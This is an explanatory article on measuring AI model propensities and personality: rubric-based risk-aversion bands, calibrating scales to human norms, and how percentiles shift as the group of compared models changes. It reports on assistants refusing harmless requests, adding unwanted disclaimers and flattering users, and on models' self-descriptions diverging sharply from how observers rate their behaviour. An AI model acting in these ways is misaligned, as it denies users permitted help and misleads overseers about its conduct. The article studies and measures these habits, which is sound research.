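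A gain of 0.019 means that the classifier orders about two more pairs of questions in every hundred correctly. The result was statistically significant (p = 0.007), but the test treated the twelve models as independent, although they come from four families and took the same six benchmarks. The gain shows only that the bands help to identify questions that models fail. The experiment did not test whether a model with a high θ on lottery questions acts more cautiously elsewhere.

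### A battery of 28 propensities

In October 2026, an overlapping team extended the method. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) publishes rubrics and questions for 28 propensities, including the Big Five traits, Schwartz's ten values, risk aversion, altruism, competitiveness and the need for power.

The rubric for risk aversion shows what its levels mean. At each level below, the respondent should still choose the option that pays more on average.

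| Limit of the band | Safe option | Gamble | Average value of the gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | $100 | 1% chance of $1,000 | $10 | Safe |
| −2 | $100 | 10% chance of $500 | $50 | Safe |
| −1 | $100 | 50% chance of $160 | $80 | Safe |
| 1 | $100 | 50% chance of $220 | $110 | Gamble |
| 2 | $100 | 50% chance of $500 | $250 | Gamble |
| 3 | $950 | 99% chance of $10,000 | $9,900 | Gamble |

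Zero on this scale means indifference to risk, not average human caution. Many people would take a sure $100 over a coin toss for $220. A model at 0 could therefore be less cautious than most people, but only human data would show by how much.

GPT-4o wrote the 8,376 questions, 48 to 420 per propensity, using the rubrics and ten contexts for each propensity, such as cybersecurity or financial advice. Each question has to separate two neighbouring levels. For example, a question with a target band from −2 to 3 should lead a respondent at −2 to pick the right option and one at −3 to pick the biased one. Every target band reaches one end of the scale. If that end means "no limit", each question follows an ordinary one-sided curve, and the battery can detect both kinds of excess only by combining questions whose bands reach the top of the scale with questions whose bands reach the bottom.

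GPT-5.1 then annotated every question with the same rubric, without seeing the target band. It returned a usable band for 8,374 of them. Both limits matched the target exactly in 30.5 percent of cases and were within one level of the target in 83.2 percent. Exact agreement was 60 percent for the target band [−2, 3] but only 8 percent for [0, 3], partly because GPT-5.1 tended to extend bands that stop at 0. Exact agreement also ranged across propensities from 62 percent for cooperativeness to 6 percent for psychopathy.

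The agreement rates, including the 83.2 percent figure, don't by themselves show that GPT-5.1 can tell a mild test of caution from an extreme one. The questions are divided equally among six target bands. An annotator who noticed only which kind of excess a question tests, and ignored how extreme it is, could always answer [−3, 1] or [−1, 3]. That annotator would be within one level every time and exactly right a third of the time, which is better than GPT-5.1 on both measures.

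The wording of the rubrics may cause some of the disagreement. The entry for level −2 covers tasks that a respondent "will FAIL" if its bias reaches −2, but the examples in that entry give −2 as the lower limit of the range in which the respondent should succeed. Two careful readers could easily rate the same task one level apart.

Even perfect agreement between the two models would show only consistency. Both come from one company, and they used the same rubrics to write and annotate the questions, so they could share misunderstandings. They could agree just as well if the risk questions actually tested arithmetic. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for the bands, and their comparison does not estimate any AI system's propensity. Evidence of validity would have to come from elsewhere, such as a finding that models with a higher θ more often check before taking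 an action they can't undo.

### Whether the levels refer to people

Neither propensity paper tested any people, though ADeLe's ability levels have a nominal link to the human population. Zhou and colleagues intended about one person in 10^(l − 1) to be able to answer a question at level l, so one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. They derived this ratio from education statistics for the knowledge scales and extended it to the other scales as a rule of thumb.

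Peter Romero, who also led the work on the battery, tested the rule with another team in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026). They collected people's results on questions from five public sources, including the PISA and TIMSS school tests and a reasoning test from UK Biobank. These samples don't represent the world's population, so the researchers had language models estimate what share of it would answer each question correctly. They then calculated the factor B by which that share falls with each level. Under the rule of thumb, B should be 10 on every scale.

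Each level up divided the number of people who could answer a question by about 32 for volume (how much reading and work a task takes), 17 for attention, 5 for knowledge and close to 1 for comprehension. About 1,000 times fewer people can therefore answer a question two levels higher on the volume scale, and 26 times fewer on the knowledge scale, while the number barely changes on the comprehension scale. A model with the same ability level on every scale would not be equally exceptional by human standards.

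The corrected scales depend on how well language models can extrapolate from one group of people to another. The researchers tested this on samples with known results by having the models predict the full sample's results from a subgroup's. On ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, while the subgroups' own results were off by about 7. On TIMSS, which compares schoolchildren in many countries, the predictions correlated about 0.5 to 0.7 with the true results. The subgroups' unadjusted results correlated 0.83, so by this measure the adjustment made the estimates worse. Estimates for the whole world require extrapolating across even larger differences.

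Propensities lack even this approximate calibration, because the method starts from the share of people who answered each question correctly, and nobody has published those figures for the propensity questions.

### From θ to a human percentile

The first step in adding human norms would be to give the same questions to a representative sample of people. With 1,000 people, the standard error of a percentile near the 90th is √(0.9 × 0.1/1000), or about one percentage point. The 350 lotteries are too many for one person to answer, but different people could answer different, overlapping sets.

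Many of the questions would need changing before they could be used to collect human norms. All ten risk-aversion contexts in the October battery cast the respondent as an AI, for example one that manages a computing budget. People would have to imagine being a machine, so their answers would reflect their ideas about AI as well as their caution. The earlier lottery questions, such as the one about $500, suit people and models equally well. The questions should also leave out any instruction to maximise the average payoff. Nervous and bold people can follow that instruction equally well, so it would hide the caution that the norms are supposed to describe.

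Further work is needed even with the rubric. It gives each question the same limits for every respondent, but this puts people and models on one θ scale only if measurement invariance holds, and that property often failed with questionnaires. As in the economic games, the money matters to people but not to a language model. If people therefore need a much better gamble before they give up the sure sum, the question's real limits differ between the groups, and the rubric cannot show this.

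To find out, researchers would estimate the limits from each group's answers and look for common items that behave alike in both. They should expect to lose many questions. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares how language models handle the same mathematics problems in English and ten other languages. It uses the 63 problems with the most stable difficulty ranking as a fixed reference and tests the other 187. Depending on the language, 34 to 63 percent of those differed significantly in difficulty from the English version. There is even more reason to expect questions about money and risk to work differently in people and machines.

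Limits estimated separately for people and models do not share a zero point or a unit. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), which fits separate scales to the answers of people and of characters played by language models, warns that positions on the two are not linked. The common items can supply the link. If b stands for their limits, a standard method converts a model's θ to the human scale by

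θ* = kθ + c, where k = SD(b for people) / SD(b for models) and c = mean(b for people) − k × mean(b for models)

In an invented example, the common items have a mean limit of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.2 on the human scale, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5 on the models' scale. Then k = 0.8 and c = 0.4, and a model with θ = 1.0 has θ* = 1.2. If people average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.8, the model's z-score is (1.2 − 0.7)/0.8 = 0.63, which is the 73rd percentile for caution. Without the conversion, it would appear to be at the 65th. If θ* has a standard error of 0.2, similar to many in the table of twelve models, the range within one standard error runs from the 65th percentile to the 81st.

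This procedure needs many separate models, because twelve are too few to estimate the limits of hundreds of questions. It also can't detect a difference that affects all the common items equally. For example, a habit of picking the safe-sounding option would look like greater caution. Repeating some questions with the gamble described as the prudent choice could reveal this habit.

Even a sound percentile would apply only to choices of this kind, because the tasks in the human risk battery correlated only weakly. It also would not replace the ideal band. A model at the 73rd percentile, with θ* = 1.2, would be too cautious for a task whose band on the human scale is [−3, 1] but suitable for one whose band is [−1, 3].

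## Scales built for models and compared across models

Adding human norms to the propensity scales would take a large new study of people. Testers can avoid this by using other AI models as the norm group. Z-scores and percentiles are calculated the same way, but the 90th percentile for caution means "more cautious than nine tenths of these models". The items no longer have to make sense to people, so testers can ask about habits specific to assistants, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers.

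### A questionnaire about assistants' habits

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items of this kind. They covered 12 candidate dimensions on which earlier research had found that assistants differ, including giving in to users, refusing too much and elaborating without being asked. Each dimension had 20 statements to rate from 1 to 5, about half of them reverse-keyed, and five scenarios with four possible responses each. Each of 25 models from 17 developers, all available in early 2026, answered every item 30 times, in a new conversation each time.

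The 12 dimensions served only as a guide for writing items. Contreras ran a factor analysis on the 240 statements, counting each model as one respondent, and kept five factors and 100 statements. The last three columns of the table show correlations across the 25 models, from a behavioural test described below.

| Factor | What high scorers say they do | Statements | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and AI judges | Human ratings and AI judges |
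|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapt to the user, structure answers, engage | 29 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | Stay within the request, withhold judgement | 26 | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Refuse ambiguous requests, act cautiously | 16 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Give original, confident opinions | 10 | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | Add disclaimers, preambles and offers of help | 19 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

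Cronbach's alpha was between 0.93 and 0.97 for all five factors. The first 15 runs and the last 15 also gave almost the same loadings, with a similarity of at least 0.957 on an index where 1 means identical patterns. But both sets of runs used the same 25 models, whose scores hardly changed from run to run, so the loadings were likely to match.

Leaving out one developer at a time is a better check. At least 90 percent of the statements stayed on their original factor, but the verbosity factor changed considerably without OpenAI's four models (a similarity of 0.61). The five-factor structure also fitted the answers poorly, with a CFI of 0.53 under a strict test and 0.65 under a looser one. Contreras does not claim that a different set of models would produce the same five factors.

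Scores also depended on the type of item. Contreras ranked the models on each dimension twice, once by their ratings of statements and once by their choices in the scenarios. The two rankings were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. A model's percentile among other models can therefore change with the question format, even when the questions concern the same habit.

### Comparing self-descriptions with replies

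In earlier studies, models' answers to human questionnaires predicted their behaviour poorly. This might be because the questionnaires relied on human concepts, as Sühr and colleagues argued, or because models' self-descriptions are uninformative whatever the concepts. Contreras could distinguish between these explanations because the new questionnaire was not based on human traits.

Each model replied five times to each of 20 everyday requests, which gave 2,500 replies. The five habits could appear in replies to these requests, but the requests did not require them. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the replies. Three AI judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each rated all the replies except those from its own developer's models.

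Self-reports correlated only 0.09 on average with the human ratings, with a 95 percent interval from −0.07 to 0.18. People and AI judges agreed with each other much better, at 0.51, so the models differed in ways that observers could see. Because the human ratings were noisy, even a perfect self-report could have reached a correlation of only 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the factor, but that is still far above what Contreras found. The average is also low by human standards. The ratings covered about a dozen replies per model, and an average over many situations should be easier to predict than a single act, which broad traits predict only weakly in people too.

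Guardedness shows the problem most clearly, because it had the most reliable human ratings. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model (z = −0.32), while people rated it far more guarded (z = 1.92). If scores are normally distributed across models, these are the 37th and 97th percentiles. Claude Opus 4.6's description of itself put it at about the 2nd percentile, but people rated it slightly above average.

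Verbosity was the partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40. That was about 71 percent of the highest value the noisy ratings allowed, but the interval included zero, and confirming a correlation of that size would take about 50 models. Self-reports of verbosity hardly predicted the number of words in a reply (0.12) and were somewhat better at predicting how often a model offered further help (0.35).

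AI judges could have hidden part of the failure. On responsiveness, self-reports correlated 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. If a single common factor explained all three measures, with loadings a for self-reports, h for human ratings and j for judges, the correlations would be ah, aj and hj. Since no loading exceeds 1,

ah ≥ (aj)(hj) = ahj²

The right-hand side comes to about 0.3, so 0.18 is too low for one common factor. The models' self-descriptions and the AI judges' ratings may both reflect an idea of a good assistant that people don't share. But with 25 models the shortfall could be due to chance, and Contreras treats it as suggestive. Whatever the explanation, anyone who uses AI judges to validate a model's self-description should check the judges against people too.

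### When a score depends on the other models

A tester can score a model's replies instead of asking it to describe itself. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, does this in AA-PersonalityBench. The firm's catalogue, *AI Model Evaluations*, describes the benchmark as a measure of how models communicate, whether or not they are correct. It has 30 judged traits, grouped into eight indexes, and 21 measured characteristics of communication. The dataset is private, which makes it harder for developers to train for the test but also stops outsiders from checking the items. The catalogue entry does not name the judges or explain how judgements become scores, and a buyer needs to know both before treating a score as a norm.

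The scoring rule decides whether a score can change when the model doesn't. Suppose judges rate replies for warmth from 1 to 5, and a model averages 3.5. A scale from 0 to 100 based on the rating alone gives it

100 × (3.5 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 62.5

whatever other models do. A scale that runs from the coldest model tested to the warmest gives

100 × (x − lowest)/(highest − lowest)

If the lowest average among the tested models is 2.5 and the highest is 4.0, the model scores 67. If someone then tests a new model that averages 4.5, the first model's score drops to 50, even though its answers are the same.

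Pairwise judgements are inherently relative. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) presents a toolkit in which AI annotators compare two models' responses to the same prompt and record the personality traits that distinguish them. "More flattering" therefore means more flattering than the comparison model, so an ordinary assistant can appear flattering if the comparison model is unusually blunt.

One way to steady such scores is to fix a reference point. In Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm explains how it does this for AA-Briefcase, a test of office work. The test combines pairwise judgements and marks for specific requirements into an Elo rating, the kind of rating used for chess players. GPT-5.5 at medium effort has a fixed rating of 1000, and the rating enters the firm's overall index as

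(Elo − 500) / 2000

with results below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. GPT-5.5 therefore gets 0.25. On the usual Elo scale, a model expected to win three quarters of its contests with GPT-5.5 would have a rating of about 1191 and get 0.35.

Artificial Analysis freezes this figure when it adds a model to the index, so later competitors do not change it. Two models added months apart may still have been rated against different competitors, and the firm reserves the right to update the reference parameters. AA-Briefcase measures ability, but anyone building a personality score from pairwise judgements would have to make the same choices.

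Other tests score each model separately, so adding a model doesn't change the scores of the others. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, scored ten models on 809 metrics, each of which describes a helpful or harmful behaviour towards users. An AI judge decided whether the behaviour occurred in simulated conversations, and its verdicts matched those of the majority of human experts in 83.3 percent of the cases the experts reviewed. The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7 percent of evaluations but avoided the undesirable ones in only 53.1 percent. The models' ranking changed with the weight given to each part of the benchmark.

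### A model's own pattern in 74.9 million word ratings

Before ranking models on a disposition, one would like to know that they differ in more than their use of the answer scale. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, response bias produced most of the differences on questionnaires. Kriegmair and Wulff looked for other differences in the word ratings mentioned earlier, which ten models gave on 14 scales, five times per word at a temperature of 1. Each rating has five parts:

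y = μ + τ + β + ι + ε

Here μ is the overall mean on the scale. The consensus τ (tau) is how far the models jointly rate this word above or below that mean, and the bias β (beta) is how far this model's ratings are above or below the others' across all words. The model's own pattern ι (iota) is the part of its rating specific to this model and this word, and ε (epsilon) is random variation between repetitions.

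In an invented example, the models' mean rating for emotional arousal is 4.5, and "storm" is rated 2 points above the average word. One model rates every word 0.5 points higher than the models do on average, and rates "storm" a further 0.7 points higher. If random variation (ε) lowers this rating by 0.2, the result is 4.5 + 2 + 0.5 + 0.7 − 0.2 = 7.5. Repeated ratings of the same word by the same model show how large ε is. The other parts can be separated because every model rates every word. A model's general tendency to rate high raises its ratings of all words, while its response to particular words changes only the ratings of those words.

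Averaged over the 14 scales, consensus accounted for 32.1 percent of the variance and the models' own patterns for 16.9 percent. Bias and random variation together accounted for the remaining 51 percent. Chance is very unlikely to have produced the models' own patterns, because when Kriegmair and Wulff simulated data without such patterns, the same analysis attributed less than 0.033 percent of the variance to them.

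The patterns also carried over from one scale to another. A model's own peculiarities on 13 scales explained 1.7 to 3.4 times as much of the variance in its pattern on the 14th as other models' peculiarities did, depending on the model. This is better evidence of stable differences between models than a high alpha on a one-sided questionnaire, because the analysis had already removed each model's general tendency to rate high or low.

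The prompts still came from studies of people. For the arousal prompt, respondents rate how they felt while reading the word, and for another, they rate how far they experience a concept by tasting. Because the prompts were borrowed, the models' ratings could be compared with published human averages, and the correlations were between 0.48 and 0.67. Calculating a model's percentile among people would require each person's ratings as well as the averages.

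A model's own pattern also depends on which other models are in the group. Suppose one of ten models rates a word 3 points above the other nine, which all agree. The group average is then 0.3 points above the nine, and the unusual model departs from it by 2.7. If its developer adds five near-copies that rate the word the same way, the average rises by 0.9 and the departure shrinks to 1.8, even though the model's rating hasn't changed.

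### A percentile that moves while the model stays the same

Norms drawn from models have the same weakness, and new releases can change them within months. Suppose an assistant checks with the user before 62 percent of the irreversible steps in a test. In January the reference group has 20 models, of which 15 check less often than the assistant and five check more often. By June, developers have withdrawn five of the 15 and released ten models that all check more often than the assistant. Five of those ten are different sizes of a single model.

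| | January | June, counting every model | June, counting the five sizes as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps the assistant checks | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Less cautious models | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| More cautious models | 5 | 15 | 11 |
| Percentile for caution | 75 | 40 | 48 |

Compared with the reference group, the assistant goes from clearly cautious to slightly careless, although a user would notice no difference. Its z-score would also change. If the reference mean rises from 52 to 65 percent and the standard deviation falls from 15 to 12 points, an unchanged score of 62 percent goes from a z-score of 0.67 to −0.25.

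The last column matters because models from one developer are not fully independent respondents. In Contreras's sample, four developers supplied 12 of the 25 models. If models from the same developer correlated 0.5 and all others were independent, the 25 would be equivalent to about 16 independent models. The standard error of a percentile near the middle would then be √(0.25/16), or about 12 points. This error matters to anyone comparing a model with AI models in general, but not to a buyer choosing only among those 25, because the ranking covers every candidate.

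The phrase "AI models in general" is ambiguous. If every model counts equally, a little-used model affects the norm as much as one with hundreds of millions of users. A norm weighted by use would describe the assistants people use, but a model's percentile would also change whenever users switched products.

Testers can separate a change in the model from a change in the norms by keeping the old reference scores. Let P₁ and P₂ be the percentiles that a score receives under the old and new norms, and let x₁ and x₂ be the model's old and new scores. Then

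P₂(x₂) − P₁(x₁) = [P₁(x₂) − P₁(x₁)] + [P₂(x₂) − P₁(x₂)]

The first bracket is the model's own change, measured against the old norms, and the second is the effect of replacing the norms. For the assistant in the table, these are 0 and −35 points. The calculation works only if both versions of the test are the same, which becomes doubtful once developers have trained models on the test.

### Versioned profiles

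*Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, May 2026) proposes building such record-keeping into the test itself. It describes a "Machine Mindprint", a profile of one version of a system in one area of use. The profile's eight parts include calibration (whether confidence matches accuracy), resistance to suggestion, stability across contexts, and the handling of sources and tools. Testers would vary the wording and social pressure of each probe, check the reliability and validity of the scores, and repeat the tests over time. The results would inform decisions about where to use the system.

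The design has two advantages over a questionnaire that a model takes once. Testers would generate new scenarios, which makes it harder for a developer to train for the test. They would also observe whether a model adjusts its confidence to the evidence, instead of accepting a phrase such as "I may be wrong" as a sign of caution. Given Contreras's results, the second feature looks necessary. However, the list of eight mixes properties of a model, such as calibration, with things testers do, such as "drift monitoring". A percentile would also need the date and membership of its reference group, because a version number on the profile does not specify the norms.

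Such a profile could help a hospital choose between two assistants, or help a developer see that a new version is more easily swayed than the last. Comparing the models with people may add little for these purposes. But ranking models against one another can hide a fault they all share. If every assistant flatters its users, the one that scores lowest for flattery may still flatter more than almost any person would.

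Some tests built for models could also be given to people, which would allow a comparison with human norms. Contreras's 20 requests are ordinary enough for people to answer, and the same raters could judge the human replies without being told who wrote them. The choice of writers would matter as much as it does for any human norm group. Nearly every assistant would rank near the top for verbosity against friends who answer a message in two lines, but might not against professional advisers.
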